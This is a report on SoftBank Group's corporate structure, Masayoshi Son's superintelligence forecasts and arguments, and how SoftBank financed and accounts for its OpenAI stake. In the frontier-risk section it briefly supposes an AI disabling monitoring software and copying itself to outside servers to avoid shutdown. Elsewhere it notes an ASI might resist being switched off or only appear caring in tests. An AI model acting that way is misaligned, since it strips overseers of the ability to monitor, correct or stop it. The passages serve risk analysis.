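# SoftBank's Pursuit of Artificial Superintelligence and Its Governance of AI

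## SoftBank's companies and how they relate to frontier AI

SoftBank Group Corp. is a Japanese investment holding company, so its results rise and fall with the value of the shares it owns in other companies. Masayoshi Son founded it in 1981 and still runs it as chairman and chief executive. Its holdings include the chip designer Arm, a Japanese mobile phone network and a large stake in OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. SoftBank Group's *Management Policy and Priority Issues to Address* (2026) describes the company's mission as realising artificial superintelligence (ASI), which generally means AI far more capable than people.

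SoftBank Group is among the largest funders of OpenAI, which trains some of the world's most capable AI models, but it has no laboratory of its own that trains such models. It had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI by November 2026, according to the Chinese business news report *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (观点新媒体, 2026).

### Who owns whom

Several companies carry the SoftBank name, and the difference between them matters for questions about AI policy. SoftBank Corp., the telecoms subsidiary, issued the SoftBank AI Ethics Policy, a set of principles for how staff develop, sell and use AI. SoftBank Group, the parent company, invested in OpenAI through a fund called Vision Fund 2.

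SoftBank Group's *Ownership* (2026) and its Japanese-language annual report, *ソフトバンクグループレポート 2026* (2026), give the following figures for the group's main holdings at the end of March 2026.

| Company | What it does | Main owners |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank Group | Investment holding company, listed in Tokyo | Masayoshi Son, 32.73% of the shares |
| Vision Fund 2 | Technology investment fund; owns the OpenAI shares | SoftBank Group, 82.8% of the equity; a company Son controls, 17.25% |
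| Arm | Chip design | SoftBank Group, 86.7% of the votes |
| SoftBank Corp. | Mobile, broadband and business services in Japan | SoftBank Group, 40.1% of the votes |
| LY Corporation | Yahoo! JAPAN and the messaging app LINE | A Holdings, 62.4% of the votes |
| SB Intuitions | Japanese-language AI models | SoftBank Corp., 100% |

Son owns a third of the parent, about twice as much as the next largest holder, a trust bank account. The subsidiaries and funds have their own chief executives, who run them with some autonomy. Even so, SoftBank Group counts Son's sudden absence among the main risks to its business and has a contingency plan for making decisions without him.

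SoftBank Group deliberately keeps its ties to these companies loose. Under its "Cluster of No. 1 Strategy", it buys into companies that lead their fields and tries to influence them, without insisting on a majority stake or a common brand. Its stated aim is to raise its net asset value (NAV), the value of its shareholdings minus its adjusted net debt. To limit borrowing, its policy is to keep that debt below 25% of the value of the shareholdings in normal times and below 35% in a crisis. It calls this ratio loan-to-value (LTV).

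Arm and Vision Fund 2 account for most of the value of SoftBank Group's portfolio. The portfolio was worth ¥71.14 trillion, or about $452 billion, on 30 September 2026, according to SoftBank Group's *Net Asset Value per Share* (2026). Arm accounted for ¥38.16 trillion of that, net of loans secured on Arm shares, and Vision Fund 2 for ¥20.07 trillion. The stake in SoftBank Corp., the company most people in Japan know as SoftBank, was worth ¥3.42 trillion, less than 5% of the total. Net asset value (NAV) was ¥59.84 trillion, and the loan-to-value ratio (LTV) was 15.9%. SoftBank Group's shares traded at ¥6,430, below the NAV of ¥10,499 per share.

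Arm licenses processor designs to other companies, which pay a royalty on the chips they sell. In March 2026 it also announced its own central processor for AI data centres, the "Arm AGI CPU". "AGI" is part of the product name and does not mean that the chip has general intelligence. SoftBank Group wholly owns two more chip designers, Ampere and Graphcore. Another subsidiary, Energy Global, builds solar plants and data centres. The other companies listed in SoftBank Group's *Group Companies* (2026) range from a genetic testing venture to a professional baseball team.

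Vision Fund 2 is the legal owner of the OpenAI shares. SoftBank Group supplies most of the fund's capital as a limited partner, a backer that leaves the running of the fund to a manager. The manager, SB Global Advisers, is a wholly owned SoftBank Group subsidiary. The fund's remaining equity belongs to MASA USA LLC, a company Son controls, which takes part in a co-investment programme that restricts its right to receive distributions. Vision Fund 2 became a shareholder of OpenAI Group PBC when OpenAI reorganised on 28 October 2025, according to SoftBank Group (2026). A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

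The Japanese operating companies form a separate branch under the same parent. SoftBank Group holds its 40% of SoftBank Corp. through a wholly owned intermediate company and, although this is less than a majority, consolidates SoftBank Corp. as a subsidiary. SoftBank Corp.'s *Matters Concerning Controlling Shareholder, etc* (2026) stresses the telecoms company's independence. Seven independent external directors make up a majority of its board, although Son also has a seat, with the title of founder. The independent directors have their own forum for vetting deals in which the parent's interests might conflict with those of other shareholders. The forum did not meet in the year to March 2026, and SoftBank Corp. had no significant transactions with its parent to disclose for that year.

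SoftBank Group controls LY Corporation through its subsidiary SoftBank Corp. and a holding company, A Holdings. SoftBank Corp. and the South Korean internet company Naver each hold half of A Holdings, which holds 62.4% of LY Corporation, according to LY Corporation's *Matters Concerning Controlling Shareholder, Etc* (2026). SoftBank Corp. treats A Holdings as its subsidiary, so all 62.4% of the votes count as SoftBank Group's as well. But SoftBank Group's economic interest in LY Corporation is only about 12.5%, because it owns 40% of SoftBank Corp., which owns half of A Holdings.

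SoftBank Corp. is the sole owner of SB Intuitions, which was founded in 2023 and develops large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, with a speciality in Japanese. Executives also move between the companies in this branch. LY Corporation's chief executive joined SoftBank Corp.'s board in June 2026, and Yoshihisa Ijiri, whose promotion to president SB Intuitions announced in *Appointment of New Representative Director* (2026), came from LINE.

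### From software wholesaler to AI investor

Son's company began as a software wholesaler. SoftBank Group's *Toward the ASI Era*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, presents the company's history since then as a series of moves following the centre of information technology from personal computers to the internet, then to broadband, smartphones and now AI. This account is tidy, but the company did change businesses.

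SoftBank entered the mobile phone business in 2006 by taking over Vodafone's Japanese network. The network adopted the SoftBank name that October, according to an online encyclopedia entry, doc.surf's *softbank group*. SoftBank bought two smaller carriers, eAccess and Willcom, in 2012 and 2013. The present SoftBank Corp. grew out of these purchases, but the legal entity is older. It started in 1986 as Railway Telecommunication, joined the group in 2006, then merged with three sister companies and took its current name in 2015, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Frequently Asked Questions*. The parent used the name SoftBank Corp. until that year, so older articles about "SoftBank Corp." usually refer to today's SoftBank Group.

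Son's reputation as an investor rests largely on SoftBank's investment of about $20 million in Alibaba in 2000, when it was a small Chinese e-commerce start-up. When Alibaba listed in New York in 2014, the stake was worth more than $50 billion. SoftBank reduced its stake over the following years and used much of the cash for new investments.

In 2017 Son tried to repeat that success on a larger scale with the first Vision Fund, which raised nearly $100 billion to buy large stakes in technology companies. Much of the money came from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and SoftBank Group's own share of the fund is about a third. Vision Fund 2 followed in 2019, but outside investors mostly stayed away, so its equity comes from SoftBank Group and Son. The best-known failure of the period was WeWork, an office rental company that filed for bankruptcy in 2023 after SoftBank had invested billions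 of dollars in it.

In the fiscal year that ended in March 2021, SoftBank Group made a net profit of ¥4,987.9 billion, then the largest in Japanese corporate history. According to its annual report, the group then lost ¥3.43 trillion on its investments in fiscal 2021, ¥835 billion in fiscal 2022 and ¥559 billion in fiscal 2023. These totals cover all the group's investments, including gains elsewhere that offset some of the Vision Funds' losses. The group gained ¥3.70 trillion on its investments in fiscal 2024 and ¥7.29 trillion in fiscal 2025.

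By then the group had turned to AI, and its 2025 annual report set out four priorities: chips, robots, data centres and the energy to run them. Its June 2026 strategy added AI models at the top of the list. SoftBank Group's holding in that category is OpenAI, whose shares it first bought in September 2024. Rising valuations of holdings such as OpenAI lifted net profit for fiscal 2025 to ¥5,002.2 billion, breaking the Japanese record that the group already held, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group’s FY 2025 Net Profit Hits Japan Record* (2026). In the quarter to September 2026, the group lost ¥1.1 trillion, about $7 billion, and its shares had fallen by about a third in a year, according to Kageyama (2026), in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*.

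### Frontier models and their risks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. ASI means AI more capable than that. Neither term has an agreed test, and people often disagree about whether a given system qualifies. In 2025 SoftBank Group expected AGI "within a few years" and ASI within ten years.

"Frontier" is a more modest term, because it only compares models with one another. A frontier model is one of the most capable at the time, so it can lose the label within months as better models appear. A frontier laboratory is a company that trains such models. In its June 2026 strategy, SoftBank Group names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies competing fiercely to improve them. SB Intuitions also trains models, but it specialises in Japanese and is not part of that competition.

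Frontier risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from these models. Harm can come from misuse, where a person directs the model towards harm. For example, someone with little training in biology could try to make a dangerous virus, with a model correcting each mistake until the work succeeds. Harm can also come from loss of human control, where the model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. For example, a model used to maintain a laboratory's computer systems could switch off the monitoring software and copy itself to outside servers so that nobody can shut it down. The usual remedies, such as banning the user, don't help in this case because nobody asked the model to do it.

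Laboratories have written rules for such cases, known as frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI published its first, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023. Under these frameworks, a laboratory tests a model for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. If the model crosses a set threshold, the laboratory must have particular safeguards in place before it goes further. If it cannot provide them, it is supposed to stop. An AI ethics policy like the one SoftBank Corp. issued instead covers matters such as fairness, privacy and transparency in the everyday use of AI. A company can follow such a policy without ever testing a model for catastrophic risks.

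### A funder without a laboratory

A frontier safety framework binds the laboratory that wrote it but not investors such as SoftBank Group, which supplies money on a scale that few others can match. When SoftBank Group discusses the dangers of its OpenAI investment, it mostly means financial risks. The examples in its June 2026 risk disclosure include failure to keep talented staff, disappointing revenue, the burden of long-term contracts for computing power, and lawsuits, but not severe harm from the models. This omission is weak evidence about what the company's managers think, since such disclosures are meant to warn shareholders about financial loss. It remains unclear whether frontier risk affects how SoftBank Group invests.

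The first question is whether SoftBank sets safety conditions, which are terms in a financing or supply deal that make money, computing power or access depend on how the recipient handles frontier risk. For instance, an investor could withhold an instalment until a laboratory completes the tests required by its own framework.

The second is how an investor of this kind affects frontier risk, with or without such conditions. SoftBank Group says that its investments help accelerate OpenAI's research and development. If they do, more capable models may arrive sooner, leaving less time to work out safeguards. But if other investors would have provided the same money, SoftBank adds less to the risk than one would expect from the amount it invested. SoftBank Group also says in its risk disclosure that, as a minority shareholder, it has only limited influence over OpenAI's strategy and decisions.

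## What Masayoshi Son means by artificial superintelligence

Masayoshi Son usually describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI 10,000 times more intelligent than people. He leaves the number out of his 2025 and 2026 shareholder letters, and in the 2026 letter he adds that ASI should be wise and act in harmony with human morality. SoftBank Group bases its strategy on what he expects ASI to be and on his belief that it will do people good.

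### Definitions and dates since 2023

Son settled on ASI as SoftBank Group's mission on 11 June 2023, he told shareholders a year later. On 21 June 2023, *Billionaire VC Masayoshi Son says ChatGPT moves him to tears* (Shin, 2023) reported that AI had led him to ask "What is mankind?" That October, he gave numerical forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and ASI at SoftBank World, an annual business conference. CNN (2023) reported the AGI forecast, and *SoftBank CEO says artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be here* (TechSpot) reported the ASI forecast.

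The table compares these figures with later ones. The 2024 figures come from the annual shareholder meeting transcript, SoftBank Group's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024), and from a CNN interview translated in Wallstreetcn's *Masayoshi Son* (2024). The last two rows come from Son's shareholder letters, SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo* and Son's *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (2026).

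| When | AGI | ASI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ten times the sum of all human intelligence, within 10 years | 10,000 times human intelligence, within 20 years |
| June 2024 | As clever as a human genius, within 3 to 5 years | 10,000 times cleverer than any genius, in about 10 years |
| October 2024 | Equal to the human brain | 10,000 times the human brain, by 2035 |
| June 2025 | No definition | Beyond the human brain, within about 10 years |
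| June 2026 | No definition | Far beyond human intelligence and "guided by wisdom", in Son's 70s |

In October 2023, Son forecast that ASI would arrive in about 2043. Eight months later he had moved the date up to about 2034, and he told shareholders that his public forecast for AGI had been deliberately cautious. His date for ASI has stayed in the mid-2030s since. The 2026 forecast is the loosest because Son turns 70 in 2027, which gives him until 2037 to meet it.

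Son also changed his point of comparison, measuring AGI against all of humanity together in 2023 and against one very clever person in 2024. There are about eight billion people, so if intelligence could be added up like weight, AGI by the 2023 definition would far exceed ASI by the 2024 one. Son would reject this sum, since he told shareholders that ASI means a mind 10,000 times cleverer than any one person, not the work of 10,000 people. SoftBank's executives have not all used the same definition. In October 2024 Junichi Miyakawa, the chief executive of SoftBank Corp., still described AGI as ten times the intelligence of humanity, according to SoftBank (2024).

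Son has been more consistent about how ASI will come about. In his 2024 letter, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, he describes ASI as a network of AGI models that make one another improve faster and faster. At that year's meeting, he compared the linked models to nerve cells and said AGI would replace human geniuses as the driver of progress. The mathematician I. J. Good described a similar process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

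### What "10,000 times" could measure

Son chose the figure of 10,000 himself. He told the 2024 meeting that nobody else had put a multiple on ASI, and that 100 times would do just as well because a genius would be equally unable to compete. On this reading, the figure means that ASI would be hopelessly far ahead of humans. But he also offers it as a definition, which requires some quantity that ASI has 10,000 times as much of as humans do.

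The figure might refer to speed of calculation. In a written question for the 2024 meeting, a shareholder asked for the logic behind the figure and pointed out that computers already calculate more than 10,000 times faster than people. SoftBank Group published the question, but the meeting's transcript contains no answer.

Son hinted at another possible measure of intelligence in his 2023 speech, as retold in a school handout from Kita City, Tokyo. He opened with a goldfish that cannot learn the letters "abc", then said that the strength of an intelligence depends on its number of neurons and on what it learns. Engineers can count the artificial neurons in a model, but the count measures the model's size, not its intelligence. An elephant's brain, for example, has about three times as many neurons as a human's.

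Test scores can't measure how many times more intelligent an AI is than a person either. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, with 100 as the average. The scale has no true zero, so someone who scores 160 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 80. Ordinary exams have a top mark, so an AI 100 times cleverer than the examiners would score the same as one 10,000 times cleverer. Miyakawa conceded much of this in his 2024 speech, when he said people would no longer be able to measure such intelligence "with known methods".

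Son uses the figure most concretely in his 2024 letter, where he suggests that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. Anyone could count accidents, but they also depend on roads, laws and the number of cars. The count would also come in only after the system was already driving people around, so nobody could use it beforehand to decide whether a new model is ASI.

Researchers generally define superintelligence without specifying how many times smarter than humans it must be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply it to a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks. A SoftBank News explainer (2023) similarly describes ASI as surpassing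 human intelligence "for every task and problem". These definitions are demanding, but people could at least check whether a model meets them by comparing it with the best human experts in each field.

The difference affects how to read Son's dates. A single system with a genius's ability in every field would be more capable overall than any one person, and many researchers would already call it superintelligent or close to it. Son calls it AGI, and in 2024 he expected it between 2027 and 2029. The dangers others associate with superintelligence could therefore arrive well before anything Son would call ASI.

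### The "No. 1 ASI platform provider"

In June 2025 Son announced that he wanted SoftBank Group to become the world's "No. 1 ASI platform provider" within ten years. In that year's letter he explains that a platform provider is a company at the core of an industry, such as Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. He says these companies become more profitable as they grow, whereas the margins of ordinary companies shrink over time. He expects a small number of ASI leaders to generate value equal to at least 5% of world GDP, with profit margins of nearly 50%. He told shareholders that he wanted to be the "organiser of the industry" and compared this to the position of technology companies in "winner takes all" markets, according to Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top 'artificial super intelligence' platform provider*.

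Son has not said how anyone would measure "No. 1", but he has said what the position would rest on. At the June 2026 meeting he named four areas, as Japan Herald's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion* reported:

- **AI models.** These supply the intelligence. SoftBank Group's partner here is OpenAI.
- **Chips.** SoftBank Group controls Arm, and Son expects AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to need more of the processors that Arm designs.
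- **Infrastructure.** This means data centres and the electricity to run them. Son considers these the biggest bottlenecks, according to Financial News (2026).
- **Robots.** These would let ASI act in the physical world. SoftBank Group agreed in 2025 to buy the robotics business of the Swiss engineering company ABB.

Son compares the four areas to the corners of an Othello board, which can decide the game for whoever takes them. SoftBank Group's position in models is less secure than a corner, where an opponent can never flip a disc. The company owns only about 13% of OpenAI, which rival laboratories could overtake at any time.

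Son has also set a target of ¥1 quadrillion (¥1,000 trillion) for SoftBank Group's net asset value (NAV) in 2042. NAV was ¥74 trillion on 23 June 2026, so it would have to grow more than thirteenfold in 16 years, or by about 18% a year. In his letter, Son points out that NAV grew 15-fold between 1994 and 2010 and 25-fold between 2010 and 2026, but growth at that pace is much harder from a larger base. Son writes that he is pursuing people's happiness, not money. He may well mean it, but he also stands to gain a great deal if investors share his view that ASI is near and will be good.

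### Why Son expects ASI to be good for people

Son has never set out his case in one place. Put together from the 2024 meeting and his letters, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People suffer from things that human intelligence has failed to prevent, such as cancer, strokes, road accidents and pandemics.
2. AGI would not change this, because it only substitutes for human intelligence. A mind 10,000 times cleverer could find solutions.
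3. Connected to robots, ASI could also do most of the work that people now do out of necessity, which would leave them freer and happier.
4. ASI will have feelings, because feelings are part of intelligence, and these feelings will develop into compassion.
5. A compassionate ASI will use its abilities to protect people.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and it is personal for Son, whose father died of cancer in 2023 and whose mother had a stroke. The second premise is weaker. Many copies of a genius-level AGI, working day and night, might well find cures that human researchers have missed. If so, people could have much of the benefit Son hopes for without building something far beyond their understanding.

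Son's argument about safety depends on the fourth and fifth premises. At the 2024 meeting, a shareholder asked whether ASI could have aspirations of its own, and Son said it could. He said that dogs and cats have feelings because their brain cells connect, and that ASI will have far more such connections. He thought that something like feelings was already appearing in GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, and that refined feelings would eventually develop into compassion. Another shareholder asked whether ASI could end war. Son said yes, and rejected the worry that AI might wipe out humanity. He was more afraid of certain people with nuclear weapons, and expected ASI to protect everyone else from harm.

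In the 2025 letter, Son writes that an AI more capable than people but without empathy "could pose significant risks". But he adds that he does not believe AI is "that foolish", because humanity created and nurtured it and it should live alongside people as a partner.

He has said little about how an AI would get its goals. In the 2026 letter he mentions agents that work day and night to advance "the goals we give them", and calls ASI a tool, a colleague and a partner. He does not say what developers should reward in training or how they could tell whether a model had adopted the intended goal. A tool that follows human goals is also quite different from the being with its own compassion that he described in 2024. The tool's safety depends on people giving it the right goals and on the training working, whereas the being's safety depends on how its character turns out.

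### From "should be wise" to "will be wise"

The standard objection is that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of it could go together with almost any final goal. Getting better at chess, for example, does not make a chess program kinder. An ASI with a goal unrelated to human welfare could harm people without hating them. It might resist being switched off, since it could not reach its goal while off.

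Having feelings, or understanding them in others, does not guarantee kindness. Cats have feelings, as Son says, but they also play with mice before killing them. A good fraudster understands exactly what the victim feels and exploits it. Son's own example of people with nuclear weapons raises the same problem, because those people are intelligent, have feelings, and grew up among other humans.

His remark that AI is not "that foolish" assumes that harming people would be a mistake from the AI's point of view, which would be true only if the AI already cared about people or needed them. In the 2026 letter, Son instead makes wisdom part of the definition of ASI. But a powerful system without wisdom would be just as dangerous even if it didn't meet that definition.

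The best reply on Son's behalf is that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and companies do not choose among them at random. They train models on human writing and reward the answers that people approve of. A model could learn a good deal of human morality this way, and Son's point that humanity "nurtured" AI can be read as a short version of this argument.

This reply is strong, but it changes his conclusion. If kindness comes from good training, greater intelligence alone gives no reason to expect it. Somebody then has to check that the training worked, which is difficult because a model that cares about people and one that has learned to appear caring may give the same answers in tests. In his letters, Son says what ASI must be like but not how anyone would verify it.

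### The warning in Kyoto

Son sounded more worried on 4 October 2026, when he spoke in Kyoto beside Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He said that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" (Constantin, 2026, *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*). He also said that countries had to build trust to control the threat, and that "we don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human". Bloomberg, which first reported the speech, called the remark uncharacteristic and linked it to recent security breaches by AI models.

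"The wrong hands" means misuse, a danger Son had played down two years earlier. In the October 2024 interview, he agreed that ASI would be very dangerous without regulation but argued that bad people could not afford the hundreds of billions of dollars needed to build a harmful one. That argument applies only to people who build a model from scratch. A criminal can use or steal a model that someone else has paid for, and some governments could afford to build their own. His call for trust between countries suggests that he now takes the risk from governments seriously.

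Loss of control is a different problem, because it can happen even when the people running a model mean well and their countries are at peace. Son may have touched on it in Kyoto. 卜's *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告*, a Chinese account, reports him saying that powerful AI models pose a graver threat than conflict among humans. This could include models that act on their own, but none of the words attributed to him describe that. His clearest statements on loss of control remain those of 2024 and 2025, when he raised the possibility and dismissed it.

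nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026), published nine days after the speech, summarises a video interview in which Son argued for speeding AI up and said that technology itself would provide solutions. He suggested dealing with cyberattacks and misbehaving AI through "good" AI agents and rules like those for cars. The comparison with cars works best for misuse. Regulators learned to make cars safer from many crashes, each of which harmed a limited number of people and left everyone else free to change the rules. People might not get a second attempt if a superintelligence escaped human control. They would also need a way to tell which AI agents are good before relying on them.

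## What SoftBank owns of OpenAI and how it paid

SoftBank Group has paid $64.6 billion, much of it borrowed, for about 13% of OpenAI. The stake is worth about $110 billion at the price of OpenAI's February 2026 funding round. The $45 billion gain is on paper, because OpenAI is not publicly traded and SoftBank Group would have to find buyers for its shares.

### Two years of purchases

The table shows how SoftBank Group built its stake in OpenAI. The amounts and shares come from SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026), *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) and *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). The 2025 valuation comes from Reuters' *SoftBank Completes $40 Billion Bet on OpenAI*. Only some of the valuations include the money that investors put in during the round.

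| Date | Amount | Valuation of OpenAI | Share of OpenAI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to March 2025 | $2.2 billion | About $157 billion, including new money | Not published |
| April 2025 | $7.5 billion | About $300 billion, including new money | Not published |
| July to December 2025, smaller purchases | $2.4 billion | Not published | Not published |
| 26 December 2025 | $22.5 billion | About $300 billion, including new money | About 11% |
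| 1 April 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion, before new money | Not published |
| 1 July 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion, before new money | Not published |
| October 2026 | $10 billion | $730 billion, before new money | About 13% |
| **Total** | **$64.6 billion** | | |

SoftBank Group itself paid $30 billion in the 2025 OpenAI deal, which news reports often call a $40 billion investment. In March 2025, SoftBank committed up to $40 billion, with part of the payment depending on OpenAI's corporate reorganisation. It then brought in other investors, who put in $11 billion, taking the total to $41 billion.

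In February 2026 SoftBank Group said it had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI so far. The first $2.2 billion and the purchases it had announced add up to $32.2 billion. The other $2.4 billion appears in its quarterly figures, which show that it invested $1.1 billion between July and September 2025 and $23.8 billion between October and December, $1.3 billion more than the December payment. It may have bought some of the extra stock from OpenAI employees, since by September 2025 it also owned units in a vehicle for their shares. It may also have bought some in an October 2025 sale of existing shares, which valued OpenAI at about $500 billion.

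The 13% figure leaves out warrants (rights to acquire more shares) held by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind the company. If the foundation used them, SoftBank Group's stake would shrink.

SoftBank Group's average price rose sharply in 2026 because it made almost half of its $64.6 billion investment in OpenAI at the $730 billion valuation, more than twice the valuation it had paid a few months earlier. The whole paper gain therefore comes from the first $34.6 billion.

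### How SoftBank Group raised the money

In 2025 SoftBank Group funded its OpenAI investment partly with money from other holdings. It sold its entire stake in the chip maker Nvidia for $5.83 billion that October and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). It also took out a bridge loan, which is short-term borrowing meant to be replaced with longer-term funding. Between April and June 2026, it repaid the last $5.5 billion of the part of the loan used for OpenAI.

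In 2026 it borrowed for all three tranches:

1. **March.** Five banks, including JPMorgan and Mizuho, agreed to lend up to $40 billion until March 2027. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists no collateral. SoftBank Group drew $10 billion for the April tranche, $10 billion for the July tranche and $10 billion more for other purposes.
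2. **August.** It arranged a separate $10 billion loan with terms that depend on the value of OpenAI's shares.
3. **Mid-September.** About 20 banks committed $11.87 billion for two years, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, summarises. On 15 September SoftBank Group was due to repay the remaining $25.9 billion of the bridge loan, six months early, as it had announced in SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026).
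4. **Late September.** It announced bonds worth $10 billion and €1 billion, its largest simultaneous bond offering. The money was mainly for the October tranche, and SoftBank Group could also cancel the $10 billion of the bridge facility that it had not used, according to News On Japan's *SoftBank Expands AI Investments With 1.76 Trillion Yen Bond Issue*.

The August and September loans come to almost $22 billion, so SoftBank Group probably repaid most of the bridge loan with other debt, which gave it more time to pay but hardly changed the total it owed. The September bonds are high-yield ("junk") bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower's credit rating is below investment grade. Interest cost SoftBank Group ¥265.8 billion in April to June 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier.

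The August loan links SoftBank Group's need for cash directly to OpenAI's value. The collateral is the borrower's cash account, and if the value of OpenAI's preferred shares falls far enough, the borrower may have to add cash to that account or repay the loan. SoftBank Group describes the loan as a financing agreement "using OpenAI shares", and some reports call it a loan backed by the stake, but the borrower did not formally pledge the shares, according to *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026).

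With an ordinary loan against listed shares, a lender that isn't repaid can take the shares and sell them on the stock market. Lenders could not easily do this with OpenAI shares, which may explain why they wanted cash instead. The drawback for SoftBank Group is that it would have to find the cash just after OpenAI had lost value, when other lenders would also be more cautious. At the end of June, before it arranged this loan, SoftBank Group had about $14 billion in cash and available credit.

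### How OpenAI's price becomes SoftBank Group's profit

SoftBank Group revalues its OpenAI shares every quarter and counts any change as a profit or loss, a method accountants call "fair value through profit or loss". Because OpenAI isn't listed on a stock market, the best evidence of its value is usually what investors paid in a recent deal. When investors value OpenAI more highly in a new funding round, SoftBank Group records a profit on the shares it already owns, even though it has received no cash.

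SoftBank Group's valuation of its OpenAI stake is consistent with the $730 billion price of the February 2026 round. It valued the stake at $79.6 billion at the end of March, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). It owned about 11% of OpenAI then, and 11% of $730 billion is about $80 billion. It has since added each new tranche at cost, so the value rose to $89.6 billion in June and $99.6 billion in September while the gain stayed at $45 billion. The October tranche would bring the value to $109.6 billion if nothing else changed.

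SoftBank Group supplied $30 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in that round, so it helped set the price that produces its own profit. That is a concern, but it isn't enough to dismiss the valuation, because other investors put in about three times as much. The price is also getting old. If a later round or a stock market listing set a lower one, SoftBank would report losses that reverse some of its past gains.

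SoftBank Group can book a gain on shares before it pays for them. Under the March 2025 deal, it had the right to buy shares in December at a price based on the $300 billion valuation. That right became more valuable as OpenAI's value rose. By the end of September 2025, three months before it paid the $22.5 billion, SoftBank Group had recorded a gain of ¥1,176.2 billion on the right. This was more than half of its ¥2,156.3 billion gain on OpenAI in the first half of that fiscal year.

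The gain on OpenAI in January to March 2026 was larger, at ¥3,934.0 billion. SoftBank Group's total investment gain for that quarter was ¥3,066.2 billion, so the rest of its portfolio had a net loss of almost ¥870 billion. The OpenAI gains from these two periods equal more than four-fifths of the ¥7.29 trillion that SoftBank Group gained on all its investments in fiscal 2025. Its record profit that year therefore depended heavily on how investors priced OpenAI, an unlisted company.

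SoftBank Group's stake in Arm is worth more than its stake in OpenAI, but Arm's share price has no direct effect on the group's profit because Arm is a consolidated subsidiary. Between April and June 2026, the rise in Arm's shares added ¥30 trillion to SoftBank Group's net asset value (NAV), while its net profit for the quarter fell from a year earlier to ¥347.3 billion.

SoftBank Group lost ¥1.1 trillion in July to September 2026, even though OpenAI's recorded value did not fall. In the half-year to September, the Vision Funds gained ¥0.71 trillion, down from ¥3.42 trillion a year earlier, according to TMTPost's *软银集团上半财年净亏损7680亿日元，去年同期盈利2.92万亿日元* (2026). That left much less to offset interest and other costs, including a $3.7 billion loss on power equipment that Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) reports. The quarter gives an idea of SoftBank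 Group's results when OpenAI's value stops rising, and a fall in that value would add to the losses.

### What a fall in OpenAI would do to the debt ratio

SoftBank Group's main promise to its lenders is to keep its loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which is its net debt divided by the value of its shareholdings, below 25% in normal times and 35% in an emergency.

Suppose that the ratio starts at L and that OpenAI makes up a fraction w of the shareholdings. If OpenAI's value falls by a fraction f, the shareholdings shrink to (1 − wf) times their old value. The debt stays the same, so the new ratio is

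L / (1 − wf)

On 30 September 2026, SoftBank Group had adjusted net debt of ¥11.30 trillion and shareholdings of ¥71.14 trillion, a loan-to-value ratio of 15.9%. Its OpenAI stake, at $99.6 billion, was about 22% of the shareholdings. If OpenAI lost half its value, the ratio would rise to 15.9% / (1 − 0.22 × 0.5), or 17.9%.

The next table repeats the calculation for falls of other sizes. The last column adds the October tranche, assuming that SoftBank Group's net debt rose by the full $10 billion and nothing else changed.

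| Fall in OpenAI's value | LTV on 30 September figures | LTV with the October tranche |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 17.7% |
| 25% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 17.9% | 20.1% |
| 100% | 20.4% | 23.2% |

Even if OpenAI became worthless, SoftBank Group would stay within its normal limit. The table slightly overstates the damage because Son's own company would bear some of the loss through its share of Vision Fund 2.

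But if OpenAI's value fell, Arm's probably would too. Arm made up more than half of the shareholdings in September, and investors value it partly for the chips that AI data centres will need. If OpenAI and Arm both lost half their value, the ratio would reach about 30% with the October tranche included, which is above the normal limit but within the emergency one. Arm's shares can move that much. They more than doubled in the three months to 30 June 2026, then fell by 23% by 5 August.

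The ratio also excludes some debt. SoftBank Group subtracts loans secured on shares such as Arm's from both its debt and its shareholdings, because those lenders can claim only the shares. This and a smaller adjustment for hybrid bonds, which count partly as equity, cut its net debt on 30 June from ¥16.26 trillion to ¥10.81 trillion. Excluding the secured loans is reasonable if SoftBank Group would let the lenders take the shares, but it would have a strong reason to repay loans secured on Arm, its most valuable holding.

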